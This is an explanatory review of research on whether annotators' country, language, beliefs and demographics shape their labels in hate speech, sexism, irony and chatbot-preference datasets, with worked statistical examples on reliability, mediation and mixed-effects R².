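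A larger problem with the comparison is that people from English-speaking countries supplied more than 70% of the ratings. An average of many ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so it will correlate more strongly with almost anything. In the acceptability task, the group with the most ratings had the highest correlation in every category the team examined. These groups were people from English-speaking countries, native speakers of English, White people, women, Christians, people with a college education and people aged 20 to 30.

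A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a single rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability:

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

A correlation shrinks with the square root of the ratings' reliability. On hate speech, agreement among people from English-speaking countries was 0.40, which can serve as an estimate of the reliability of a single rating. The English-speaking countries supplied about 13 ratings per text, so their averages have a reliability of about 0.90. East Asian volunteers gave 154 ratings for 300 posts, so most of their averages were a single rating, with a reliability of about 0.40.

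If East Asian volunteers held exactly the same views as those from English-speaking countries, the small number of ratings alone would reduce their correlation from 0.70 to about 0.47, which is what Santy and colleagues found. The other clusters scored between 0.32 and 0.40, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole difference for them, but the raw correlations greatly exaggerate the difference.

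The contrast between native and non-native speakers of English is more reliable, because both groups supplied a good number of ratings. On hate speech, the correlation was 0.70 for native speakers and 0.46 for non-native speakers. By the same calculation, having fewer ratings would have lowered the non-native speakers' correlation only to about 0.62. On acceptability, it would have lowered their correlation to about 0.73, but the actual figure was 0.62. Some real difference seems to remain in both tasks. It could come from language, culture, or both, since most non-native speakers presumably grew up outside the English-speaking countries.

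### Is it region or moral values?

People in two regions may disagree about what is offensive because they hold different values. Xu and Jurgens write that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more strongly than geographic or cultural background does, citing a companion analysis to *D3CODE* by the same four researchers. *D3CODE* itself grouped annotators once by region and once by moral profile. It found, however, that the regional groups were generally more distinct from one another than the moral groups.

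The companion analysis found that individual moral concerns, especially care and purity, partly accounted for the differences in ratings between cultures. This is a mediation effect, meaning that region is associated with values, which are associated with ratings.

Suppose 100 people in each of two regions rate a crude joke about religion, and 80 people in the first region and 30 in the second care a great deal about purity. In both regions, 90% of those people find the joke offensive, as do 20% of the others.

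| | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| Care about purity and find it offensive | 72 of 80 | 27 of 30 |
| Don't care about purity and find it offensive | 4 of 20 | 14 of 70 |
| Total who find it offensive | 76 of 100 | 41 of 100 |

The share of people who object differs by 35 percentage points between the regions, but two people with the same view of purity are equally likely to object wherever they live. Researchers who recorded only region would therefore miss that differences in values account for the gap.

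In this example, the moral groups are more distinct than the regions. D3CODE found the reverse, which can happen because real regions also differ in ways that a morality questionnaire doesn't measure, such as local taboos, familiarity with American slang and command of English. A moral profile also combines six values, some of which may have little to do with a particular comment. People who share a profile but come from eight regions can therefore disagree a good deal, even if care and purity predict an individual's ratings well.

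The comparison of groups shows which way of sorting people produces the most distinct groups, while the mediation analysis is a way to look for what might explain the regional differences. Neither can prove that people's values cause their ratings, since something else, such as a religious upbringing, may shape both.

Santy and colleagues report results that are compatible with either finding. They didn't measure volunteers' values, so they can't tell whether those from different clusters disagreed because of them. They suggest that attitudes and beliefs may be a more reliable guide to a person's perspective than demographics.

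### What about conversations with chatbots?

Lora Aroyo and colleagues built DICES, a well-known pair of datasets, in 2023 to study how people judge the safety of chatbot conversations. Despite their size, the datasets are of limited use for comparing countries. In the smaller one, 123 raters each judged all 350 conversations, which gives 43,050 ratings. This design is excellent for comparing groups because everyone saw the same texts, but all the raters lived in the United States. The larger one has 990 conversations with about 73 ratings each. Its raters lived in the United States and India, so it can compare two countries at most.

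*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) uses five datasets with individual annotators' labels, including EPIC and the smaller part of DICES, to test programs that predict how particular people will label texts. It lists nationality among the recorded annotator details only for EPIC.

PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, covers many more countries, with 1,500 participants from 75 of them. But participants held their own conversations with chatbots and rated the replies they received, so two people hardly ever rated the same text. A difference in ratings between two countries could therefore come from the subjects people chose to discuss. Researchers can use PRISM to study what people in different places want from a chatbot, but not to isolate differences in how they judge the same text.

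The number of ratings per text matters as well as the number of countries. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) reanalysed both parts of DICES and two American datasets, one by Kumar and colleagues and one by Sap and colleagues, to find out how often a split between annotators could be traced to a group such as women or older people. They did not look at countries, but the same problem arises in comparisons between countries.

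Comments in the American datasets usually had five or six ratings each. For each comment, the researchers tried every possible group of at least three annotators, and for some comments every group was divided. In DICES, which had much larger panels, they could always find a group that was not divided. They concluded that a reliable analysis typically needs no more than 20 annotators per comment. By that standard, CREHate and D3CODE have enough labels per text and EPIC has far too few.

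Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also warn that opposite disagreements can cancel out. Suppose Singaporeans are stricter than Australians about insults to religion and more relaxed about swearing. Their average ratings across a dataset could be identical even though they disagree about many texts. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing countries post by post.

### What can't a shared English text show?

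Annotators have to read English to rate a shared English text, and this affects who takes part. Frenda and her co-authors accepted only native speakers. Lee and colleagues chose countries where English is widely used in public life. D3CODE screened annotators for English proficiency, and Santy and colleagues' volunteers had to understand statements and posts in English.

Selecting annotators by their English could make countries look more alike than they are. In many countries, people who read English well are likely to be more educated than others there and to see more American films and social media, so they may judge insults more like Americans do. Weak English could make countries look more different, because people who miss a joke or don't know a slur will give different labels for reasons that have little to do with their values. Both effects may be present in the same dataset, and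 the labels don't show which is stronger.

Agreement also varied with where the texts came from. In CREHate, the average pair of countries agreed on 80.5% of the posts from the older, mostly North American dataset, but on only 76.2% of those collected in the other four countries. Agreement was lowest on the Australian posts, at 72.9%. Using American texts may therefore understate national differences, perhaps because people in other countries have learned how Americans talk about race and religion. But the posts from the other four countries also include many comments on news videos, which express more opinions about divisive issues, and that alone could lower agreement.

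Even a clear difference between countries may be caused by something other than country. Lee and colleagues found significant differences by country, education, race and gender, but they tested each one separately. They balanced gender when recruiting annotators, but not education or race. If one country's annotators were more likely to have university degrees, for example, some of the effect of education would look like an effect of country.

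Researchers could separate some of these causes with existing data. Santy and colleagues recorded each volunteer's country, native language and education, so an analysis could compare people who share a native language and a level of education but grew up in different places. The small clusters would limit this analysis. For example, volunteers from Baltic countries supplied 54 ratings of hate speech in total, which is too few to divide by education and language.

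A country's average also hides disagreement within the country. Lee and colleagues note that Singapore has Chinese, Malay and Indian populations, and that their dataset treats Singaporeans as one group. Singaporeans may disagree among themselves about a post on Malays as sharply as they disagree with Britons.

People often insult each other, joke and complain in a language other than English. A bilingual Indian's rating of an American insult shows how that person reads American English, but not how they would rate an insult in Hindi, where they would know the tone, the history of the word and the sort of people who use it. To learn that, researchers need Hindi texts and Hindi-speaking annotators.

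## Which datasets record annotators' backgrounds in languages other than English?

At least two public datasets with annotator-level records in a language other than English existed before 2024. ArMIS contains Arabic tweets, and EXIST 2023 contains Spanish and English tweets. Hu and Collier wrote in 2024 that they had found no such dataset, so they had missed some, though these were few and recorded little about each person. Larger collections in several languages have appeared since. But many makers of non-English datasets still describe their annotators only as a group, or have too few annotators to separate the effect of a background from one person's habits.

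### Was the 2024 statement correct?

Four possible counterexamples predate the statement.

| Dataset | Language | Persona variables | Linked to single labels? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArMIS (2022) | Arabic | Gender, religious belief | Yes | Yes |
| EXIST 2023 | Spanish and English | Gender, age group | Yes | Yes |
| ToLD-Br (2020) | Brazilian Portuguese | Gender, sexual orientation, ethnicity, age | Not in the usual file | Labels only |
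| Polish studies of emotion and offence | Polish | Personality, among others | Yes, within the research | Unconfirmed |

Almanea and Poesio (2022) published each annotator's labels alongside their gender and religious position in *ArMIS*, and promised to put the data on GitHub. A 2023 contest on learning from disagreement used the dataset, and its report, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), identifies the annotators as a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman.

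EXIST is a contest in which research teams build programs to detect sexism in social media posts. For the 2023 edition, six people labelled each of about 10,000 tweets. *AI-UPV at EXIST 2023* (2023), a paper by one of the competing teams, lists the fields in the data, which include each annotator's identifier, gender, age group (18–22, 23–45, or 46 and over), and labels. This is a better counterexample than ArMIS because hundreds of people labelled the tweets. In ArMIS, one man was the only conservative annotator for almost all of the labels, so the effect of being conservative can't be separated from his individual judgment.

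For ToLD-Br, João Leite and colleagues had 42 volunteers, chosen for their variety, label 21,000 Brazilian tweets for toxic language. Three volunteers labeled each tweet. The file that most researchers use gives the number of annotators who chose each kind of abuse, but not who they were.

The Polish studies are harder to judge because part of the work used English comments from Wikipedia, and neither published list of datasets includes a Polish one with public annotator-level records. Researchers in Wrocław have spent years predicting how individual readers will react to a text, and Frenda and colleagues cite several of their papers as examples of personalised modelling. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2023 study by members of the group on personality, which is a richer persona variable than age or gender. It found that agreeable and conscientious annotators tended to be more lenient.

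Like Hu and Collier, other researchers missed the earlier datasets. The paper on IndoToxic2024, an Indonesian dataset from the same year, reports finding only one hate speech dataset with annotators' demographics, the American one by Kumar and colleagues. Xu and Jurgens's 2026 list includes ArMIS but still leaves out EXIST.

### How much can a small panel show?

Almanea and Poesio wanted to know whether gender and religious belief affect what people call misogynistic. They collected 964 tweets in a mixture of Arabic dialects, and three people labelled all of them. Each annotator described their Islamic beliefs as liberal, moderate or conservative.

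| Annotator | Tweets labelled misogynistic |
|---|---|
| Liberal woman | 311 (32%) |
| Moderate woman | 448 (46%) |
| Conservative man | 424 (44%) |

The liberal woman and the conservative man agreed least (kappa 0.444). The moderate woman agreed about equally with the liberal woman (0.572) and the conservative man (0.552). Almanea and Poesio inferred that belief matters more than gender, because the two women differed considerably while the moderate woman and the conservative man labelled similar numbers of tweets as misogynistic. But there was only one annotator per belief, and the liberal woman may simply have had a high threshold for calling anything misogynistic.

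They therefore asked 32 more people to label 11 especially controversial tweets.

| Belief | People | Labels of "misogyny" |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 5 | 44 of 55 (80%) |
| Moderate | 24 | 190 of 264 (72%) |
| Conservative | 3 | 13 of 33 (39%) |

Belief made a statistically significant difference and gender did not. But the liberals now chose "misogyny" most often, whereas the liberal woman in the main study had chosen it least often. The choice of tweets may explain some of the reversal, and her labels may also have reflected her temperament more than her beliefs.

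The second result depends on three conservative men. Liberal and moderate men both chose "misogyny" 73% of the time, and the difference between liberal and moderate women was not significant. The test also treated each person's 11 answers as independent, although someone with a high threshold for calling a tweet misogynistic will apply it to all 11. The ArMIS annotators disagreed in a consistent way, but the dataset is weak evidence that their beliefs were the reason.

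For *IndoToxic2024*, Susanto, Wijanarko and colleagues (2024) recruited 19 people, one of them from the research team, to label Indonesian texts from the months before the 2024 presidential election. The texts came from Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and a fact-checking site. Groups that had been targets of hate in earlier elections, such as Shia Muslims, Chinese Indonesians and disabled people, proposed representatives to do the labelling.

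The dataset records ten facts about each annotator: age, gender, ethnicity, religion, disability, education, job status, place of residence, whether the person is LGBTQ+, and which presidential candidate they voted for. Many of the answers, such as "Ahmadiyya" (a Muslim minority) or "candidate no. 2", make sense only in Indonesia. The dataset's public page has instructions for loading the annotator information.

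IndoToxic2024 has 43,692 entries. Each entry includes the ten facts about its annotator, so an entry is probably one person's label and not a separate text. The researchers assigned most texts at random with respect to gender, so men and women should have received about the same share of toxic texts. The men labelled 19.3% of their texts toxic and the women 13%. In similar tests, the researchers found significant differences by every characteristic examined except place of residence.

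But only six of the annotators were men, so one strict man could produce the whole difference. If each man labelled the same number of texts, and five of them chose "toxic" for 13% of their texts, as the women did overall, while the sixth chose it for 51%, the men's total would still be 19.3%. The difference would be statistically significant in a test that counts thousands of labels as independent.

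Susanto and colleagues also compared agreement within and between the sexes using Gwet's AC1, which is more stable than kappa when one label is rare. Agreement was 0.61 among women, 0.54 among men, and 0.58 between women and men. If gender divided the annotators, agreement between women and men should have been lower than within either group, but it was higher than among men.

Their third test used programs trained on the labels of Muslim or non-Muslim annotators. Scores closer to 1 mean better predictions.

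| Program trained on labels from | Score on non-Muslims' labels | Score on Muslims' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Muslims | 0.605 | 0.597 |
| Muslims | 0.628 | 0.660 |

Each program was better at predicting labels from the group it was trained on, which the researchers took as a sign that the groups see hate speech differently. But the program trained on Muslims' labels predicted non-Muslims' labels better than the program trained on non-Muslims' labels did. The Muslims' labels may have been more numerous or more consistent, and so easier to learn from.

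All the annotators had also trained on a shared codebook until they agreed well enough, which may have removed some of the differences the researchers later looked for.

Susanto, Wijanarko and colleagues (2025) later built a larger Indonesian dataset with 29 annotators, described in *A Multi-Labeled Dataset for Indonesian Discourse*. It covers toxicity and political polarisation in 28,477 texts from the same months and platforms as the earlier one, so the two datasets probably overlap. Because 55.4% of the texts have only one annotator each, researchers can compare how different people judged the same text only in the remaining 12,700 or so.

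*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes MuDAS, a dataset about sexism for which nine people labelled 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled all the comments in that dialect. Every annotator was a national of the matching country, born there and still living there. Bazaid and Zubiaga adopted these rules after a pilot that selected people by residence alone, in which some participants' labels differed sharply from the rest. Such rules match annotators more closely to the text, but they can also exclude people who belong to a country and see things differently, such as migrants.

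MuDAS keeps every annotator's labels. Its nine annotators, all aged 20 to 31, are split into three panels of two men and one woman, so any comparison by gender within a panel would be between one woman and two men. Researchers also cannot compare Saudis with Egyptians directly, because annotators labelled only comments in their own dialect. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest adding labels from speakers of other dialects later. *GENDIS* (2026), which had three annotators each in India, Kenya and Nigeria, likewise concludes that its panels were too small to attribute disagreement to demographics.

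### Which datasets have larger pools?

EXIST has many more annotators than the Arabic and Indonesian datasets. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 390 people labelled 3,660 Spanish tweets and 348 labelled 3,260 English ones in the training part of the 2024 edition, with only 13 people in both groups. They worked in separate teams of six, and each team labelled about 57 tweets.

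This design suits comparisons by gender and age. The organisers chose annotators who varied in both, so men and women on a team read the same tweets. There were 65 Spanish teams, so one strict man would affect only one comparison out of 65. The design is less suited to comparing Spanish speakers with English speakers, because they read different tweets.

Among the English annotators, the share of tweets that a person labelled sexist ranged from 10.5% to 93%, partly because the teams' tweets differed.

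The 2023 data recorded only the annotators' gender and age group. For the 2024 edition, *Bilingual Sexism Classification* (2024) also lists country, level of study and ethnicity, and *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark* (2025) lists the same five variables. The tweet counts did not change between 2023 and 2024, so the organisers probably added the new variables to the same collection. The annotators came from Prolific and followed guidelines written by gender experts, which may have made their labels more alike than their private opinions.

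The contest focused on programs rather than on differences between groups of people, but one result that Bazaid and Zubiaga report shows why individual labels are worth keeping. The team that ranked first for yes-or-no answers came only 14th to 16th for predicting how the annotators' labels were divided.

MultiPICo, which Silvia Casola and colleagues released in 2024, covers more languages than any other dataset here. Its annotators judged whether a reply on Twitter or Reddit was ironic, as in EPIC, which supplied its English part. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) gives its size:

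| Feature | MultiPICo |
|---|---|
| Languages | Arabic, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish |
| Exchanges | 18,778 |
| Annotators | 506 |
| Labels | 94,342 |
| Labels per exchange | 2 to 21, about 5 on average |
| Persona variables | Gender, age, ethnicity and six others |

Casola and colleagues reported that demographic groups can differ significantly in what they call ironic, but there is much less evidence for any one language than for all of them combined. EPIC had 74 annotators, which leaves about 430 for the other eight languages, or 54 each on average. Dividing 54 people by gender and three age groups leaves nine per group. Each exchange has about five labels, so two groups will rarely both have enough labels on the same exchange for a direct comparison.

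MultiPICo's texts differ between languages, as EXIST's do, so it is better suited to asking the same question separately in each language, for example whether older and younger people judge irony differently in both Italian and Hindi. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), which tested language models on data that records annotators' backgrounds, used only the English part of MultiPICo.

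Community Alignment is larger still and uses a different task. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) paid 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose the best of four chatbot replies. Of the dataset's 233,319 comparisons, 66% are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. In PRISM, the earlier collection of chatbot conversations, only about 1% of 27,172 comparisons were not in English.

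The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, so the dataset also records more of each person's preferences. At least ten people judged the same replies to each of 2,582 prompts. Those shared prompts account for at least 11% of the comparisons. Many of the other comparisons used prompts that annotators wrote themselves, so they are as hard to compare between people as the ratings in PRISM. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of comparisons, which can help researchers tell a difference in values from a complaint about style.

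The team built a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country, though this doesn't make the subset representative in other ways. Annotators came through a data labelling platform and earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

Zhang and colleagues' main evidence on group differences comes from a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as for travel advice, with four replies to each. Professional translators had put the requests and replies into the local languages, so people in different countries judged the same material without reading English.

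Three of the four replies differed in values. One leaned towards one end of a scale, another towards the opposite end, and the third was balanced. One scale ran from religious tradition to secular reasoning, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. The researchers averaged each person's choices to place them on the two scales.

In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but substantial numbers preferred each combination of values. A chatbot designed for "the Brazilian user" or "the Indian user" would therefore suit many Brazilians or Indians badly.

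The researchers also found that annotators' choices can reveal such differences only if the replies differ. When they drew four ordinary replies from a model, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, so people who wanted one would often have had none to choose. Asking one model to write four replies that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to produce three of the four opening replies in Community Alignment. If the replies are too similar, a dataset could record everyone's religion in detail and still show almost no effect of religion on their choices.

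### When is a description of the group enough?

A description of the annotators as a group is enough for some purposes. The 14 people who labelled online attacks in Indonesian, Malay and other languages for Haber, Vidgen and colleagues had to apply fixed guidelines rather than their own views, but the researchers still published the annotators' nationalities and countries of residence. Only two of the 14 were Malaysian, so readers can question whether the panel knew enough about Malaysian usage, although they can't use the group description to check whether the guidelines suppressed differences between nationalities.

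Larger projects also publish such summaries. *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (2024) has tables describing 136 annotators who labelled news posts for bias or propaganda. About half were native Arabic speakers, 31% were native Urdu speakers, 77% were women, and 48% were aged 18 to 24.

Several research teams deliberately recruited annotators from varied backgrounds, then discarded the data that could have shown whether those backgrounds mattered. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) describes an Indonesian dataset from 2017 whose makers recruited three students of different religions, races and genders. They then removed every tweet on which the students disagreed, so the 713 that remain contain no evidence that the students' backgrounds made any difference.

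Two women and one man labelled about 6,600 tweets for *Let-Mi* (2021), a dataset of misogyny in Levantine Arabic. The women agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.862 and with the man at 0.816 and 0.808. The paper attributes some of the disagreement to gender, although the panel had only one man. According to Bazaid and Zubiaga, the dataset does not keep each annotator's labels.

*MISO-BR* (2026), a Brazilian dataset about misogyny, also had three annotators, one of them a woman. The paper acknowledges this as a limitation. Majority vote settled disagreements, so the two men outvoted the woman whenever they agreed with each other.

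*The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021), which covers aggression in Meitei, Bangla and Hindi, describes each annotator individually. For example, a 31-year-old Bengali Muslim woman working in Gangtok labelled Bangla comments. Such a description is more informative than an average age, but it may also identify her.

### Which languages and tasks do the records cover?

The table below includes only datasets that link annotators' backgrounds to individual labels. The numbers for MultiPICo and Community Alignment are averages across their languages or countries, and the annotators may not have been spread evenly.

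| Language | Dataset | Task | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | ArMIS | Misogyny | 3, plus 32 for 11 tweets |
| Arabic | MultiPICo | Irony | About 54 |
| Dutch | MultiPICo | Irony | About 54 |
| French | MultiPICo | Irony | About 54 |
| French | Community Alignment | Chatbot replies | About 720 |
| German | MultiPICo | Irony | About 54 |
| Hindi | MultiPICo | Irony | About 54 |
| Hindi | Community Alignment | Chatbot replies | About 720 |
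| Indonesian | IndoToxic2024 | Hate speech | 19 |
| Indonesian | 2025 dataset by the same team | Toxicity, polarisation | 29 |
| Italian | MultiPICo | Irony | About 54 |
| Italian | Community Alignment | Chatbot replies | About 720 |
| Portuguese | MultiPICo | Irony | About 54 |
| Portuguese | Community Alignment | Chatbot replies | About 720 |
| Spanish | EXIST | Sexism | 390 in the 2024 training data |
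| Spanish | MultiPICo | Irony | About 54 |

Hu and Collier could find no such languages, so nine is a clear improvement, but the coverage depends heavily on MultiPICo. Without it, Dutch and German would drop out, and Arabic would have only three annotators for most of its texts. No East Asian or sub-Saharan African language appears, though the published lists may have missed some, as they missed EXIST. Susanto and colleagues' 2025 comparison of datasets marks a Korean and a Vietnamese dataset as including "identity". It is unclear whether that means the identity of the annotators or of the people the texts attack, so both datasets need checking.

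The tasks vary even less than the languages. Apart from polarisation and chatbot replies, they are all about irony, sexism or abuse. Those subjects suit research on disagreement, but a person's background may matter less, or differently, when they judge politeness, emotion or whether an action is acceptable. English has datasets with annotators' backgrounds for all three. Publicly releasing the Polish emotion data with each reader's background would add a missing language and a missing task.

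## How much of a person's label does their background explain?

In most of the datasets that researchers have tested, an annotator's recorded background explains only a small part of their labels. Hu and Collier calculated the share for ten English tasks and got values between 0.5% and 10.6%. These figures suggest that background matters little for some purposes, such as predicting one American's label from their age and gender. They are much weaker evidence about differences between countries, because most of the ten tasks had annotators from only one or two countries, so background records from outside the United States may still be worth collecting.

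### How does the regression work?

Labels vary for several reasons at once. Some comments are nastier than others, some groups of people may be stricter than others, and individuals have their own habits and moments of carelessness. Hu and Collier separated these sources with a mixed-effects regression:

label = overall average + effect of persona variables + effect of the text + remainder

The persona effects are "fixed", meaning the model estimates one number for each category, such as being a woman, and adds it to every label from people in that category. The text effect is a "random intercept", meaning each text gets its own starting level. A threat might start two points above average and a recipe one point below. The model compares people's labels with the levels of the texts they read, so men won't look strict just because they happened to receive nastier comments.

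Let *F* be the variance of the persona effects across all the labels, *T* the variance of the text effects, and *E* the variance of the remainder. Then:

marginal R² = *F* / (*F* + *T* + *E*)

conditional R² = (*F* + *T*) / (*F* + *T* + *E*)

*The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient* (Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth, 2017) defines marginal R² as the share of the variation that the fixed effects explain, and conditional R² as the share that the fixed and random effects explain together. Subtracting marginal R² from conditional R² gives the share that the text explains.

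For the toxicity ratings by Sap and colleagues, marginal R² is 0.045 and conditional R² is 0.611. Background therefore explains 4.5% of the variation and the text explains 56.6% (61.1 minus 4.5). The unexplained 38.9% includes personal strictness, unrecorded beliefs, careless answers, and any reaction a group has to some texts but not others.

### What did the ten tasks show?

Hu and Collier used datasets described earlier, as well as POPQUORN, which has Americans' ratings of offensiveness and politeness, and SBIC, which covers social bias in online posts.

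| Task | Annotators' location | Background | Text | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues) | United States | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Acceptability (Social Chemistry) | Mostly United States | 9.7% | 33.5% | 56.8% |
| Irony (EPIC) | Five countries | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Toxicity (Sap and colleagues) | United States | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Sentiment | United States | 3.6% | 29.3% | 67.1% |
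| Social bias (SBIC) | United States and Canada | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | United States | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Hate speech (NLPositionality) | 87 countries | 1.7% | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | United States | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Acceptability (NLPositionality) | 87 countries | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% |

Hu and Collier state the range as 1.4% to 10.6% in their text, but their table lists 0.5% for one of the NLPositionality tasks. Half of the ten values are below 3.5%.

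The background share depends partly on the choice of texts. A dataset that mixes recipes with threats will have a large text share, which leaves less for everything else. Dividing the background share by the sum of the background and left-over shares roughly removes this influence and gives the proportion of disagreement about the same text that background explains. For Sap and colleagues' ratings, that is 4.5 / (4.5 + 38.9), or about 10%. Across the ten tasks it ranges from 1% to 15%, so background leaves most disagreement about a given text unexplained.

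Persona variables explain much more of the variation in answers to political questions. In the 2012 American National Election Studies survey, they explained 71.9% of the variation in how people voted for president. Hu and Collier also ran regressions on 21 other questions from the survey, using 600 respondents, and the variables explained between 22% and 66% of the variation in answers. They suggest that political polarisation has made American votes easier to predict. Survey writers also try to remove ambiguity from their questions, whereas tweets are open to interpretation. The comparison is only approximate, because a vote and a five-point rating are different kinds of outcome. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* calls calculating R² for mixed models particularly contentious, partly because it is unclear how to define the unexplained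 variation for outcomes such as yes-or-no answers.

The choice of persona variables also matters. For Sap and colleagues' data, Hu and Collier list race, gender and political leaning. But Sap and colleagues found a correlation of −0.57 between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts, which, when squared, means those beliefs explained about a third of the variation. This share is not strictly comparable with the 4.5%, since averaging each person's ratings over several posts would give a higher correlation than using single ratings. Still, an attitude closely related to the texts seems to be far more informative than general demographics applied to a broad mixture of posts.

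### Why might the shortage not matter?

The argument against worrying about the shortage is that if persona variables explain around 3% of labels in a typical dataset, a new dataset from Brazil or Kenya with the same variables will probably do little to help predict labels. Researchers might do more good by spending the money on more texts or on more labels from each person.

Treating a group's average as a fact about each member is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men call a comment sexist. A program that always guesses "sexist" for women and "not sexist" for men will be right 60% of the time, ten points better than tossing a coin. The groups do differ, but knowing an annotator's gender only slightly improves a guess about that person's label.

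Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps a program predict individual labels. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 people from Kumar and colleagues' dataset, converted to yes-or-no labels. Their baseline program had a shared part that processed the comment and a separate final layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they repeated this with randomly assigned groups.

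The scores for gender are below. They combine accuracy on toxic and non-toxic comments, and 100 would be perfect.

| Annotators | Individual layers only | With real groups | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Non-binary people | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |

None of the differences between the programs was statistically significant, for gender or for the other three attributes. But every program had already learned from each annotator's own labels. Someone who has seen 20 of a woman's ratings may gain nothing from knowing her gender, even if it would have been useful beforehand. Orlikowski and colleagues write that their results do not refute the usefulness of demographics.

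*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) later covered that case. It trained Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, on 147,648 labels from 2,614 people. The five tasks were rating intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), the annotator's ID number, or both.

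When the test included people whose labels the model had already seen, demographics improved its predictions a little and the identification number improved them much more. Using both made no substantial difference compared with using the number alone. When all the people in the test were new to the model, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

Most of the gain from demographics with familiar people came from annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique, so the description identified them individually. There was no consistent gain for people who shared their combination with many others. The model had apparently learned the habits of particular individuals and almost nothing general about groups.

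This is the best evidence that basic demographic records have limited value for prediction. But Orlikowski and colleagues also discuss work by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics helped more than identification numbers did. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the effects of demographics on these labels may be small, rather than too hard for a model to learn.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos offer a different kind of support. They found comments on which every possible group of three or more annotators was divided, and they call this "inherent polarization" because no grouping of the available people could account for it. But with only five or six ratings per comment, this can happen even when background matters. Suppose two women rate a comment 1, two men rate it 3, and a fifth person rates it 5. Gender would fully explain the difference between the first four ratings. Yet any three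 of the five people include two whose ratings are at least two points apart, with nobody in between, so every group of three or more counts as divided. The method misses the agreement within each pair because it ignores groups of two. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos acknowledge that having too few annotators may be the cause.

The same study also has evidence that background does matter. Its score for whether a group accounts for division among annotators was statistically significant for at least one racial group in three of the four datasets and for men or women in two. The score's meaning is unclear, because a positive score under the published formula means that members of a group are more divided among themselves than random groups are, but the accompanying text describes it as disagreement with everyone else. The results are therefore some evidence that race and gender are related to the divisions,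 but they don't show how.

These studies are also not fully independent, because their data overlap. The 2023 experiment used Kumar and colleagues' data, the 2025 experiment shares three tasks with Hu and Collier's table, and Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos used the toxicity datasets by Kumar and colleagues and by Sap and colleagues. Much of the evidence comes from repeated analysis of a few American datasets.

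### Can a small share hide a large difference?

A small R² can correspond to a difference that most people would consider important. When two groups are the same size and about half of all labels are "yes" rather than "no", the share of variation explained is roughly the square of the gap between the groups' rates of "yes" labels. In the example where 60% of women and 40% of men answer "yes", the gap is 0.2, so gender explains about 0.2², or 4%, of the variation. Yet a newspaper that let only men decide which comments to remove would get noticeably different results from one that let only women decide.

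Group membership explains even less of the variation when one group is small. If the stricter 60% group makes up 95% of the annotators and the 40% group makes up 5%, the gap is the same, but group membership explains only about 0.8% of the variation. A small minority can therefore see things differently from everyone else even when R² is low.

Differences that affect only certain texts are even easier to miss. For each category, Hu and Collier's model adds the same amount to every text, so it detects only whether a group gives higher or lower labels overall. For example, two groups of equal size might rate 100 comments. On 95 of them, half of each group chooses "offensive". On the other five, everyone in the first group chooses "offensive" and nobody in the second group does.

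| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 95 ordinary comments | 50% offensive | 50% offensive |
| 5 divisive comments | 100% offensive | 0% offensive |
| All 100 comments | 52.5% offensive | 47.5% offensive |

The overall gap is five points, so R² is 0.05², or 0.25%. It would be even lower if the second group were the strict one on some of the five comments. Yet the two groups disagree completely about all five, which may be the comments a moderator needs help with.

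Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for such patterns in four English datasets on harmful language. They measured over 300 features of each text, such as how many slurs or names it contained, and tested whether the annotators' traits changed the effect of those features. In POPQUORN and a hate speech dataset, no background trait had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations of traits and text features did. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised the offensiveness ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. In the hate speech dataset, among conservatives, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones, while among liberals they gave higher ratings. A regression without combinations would average these opposite effects and show little or no effect of age.

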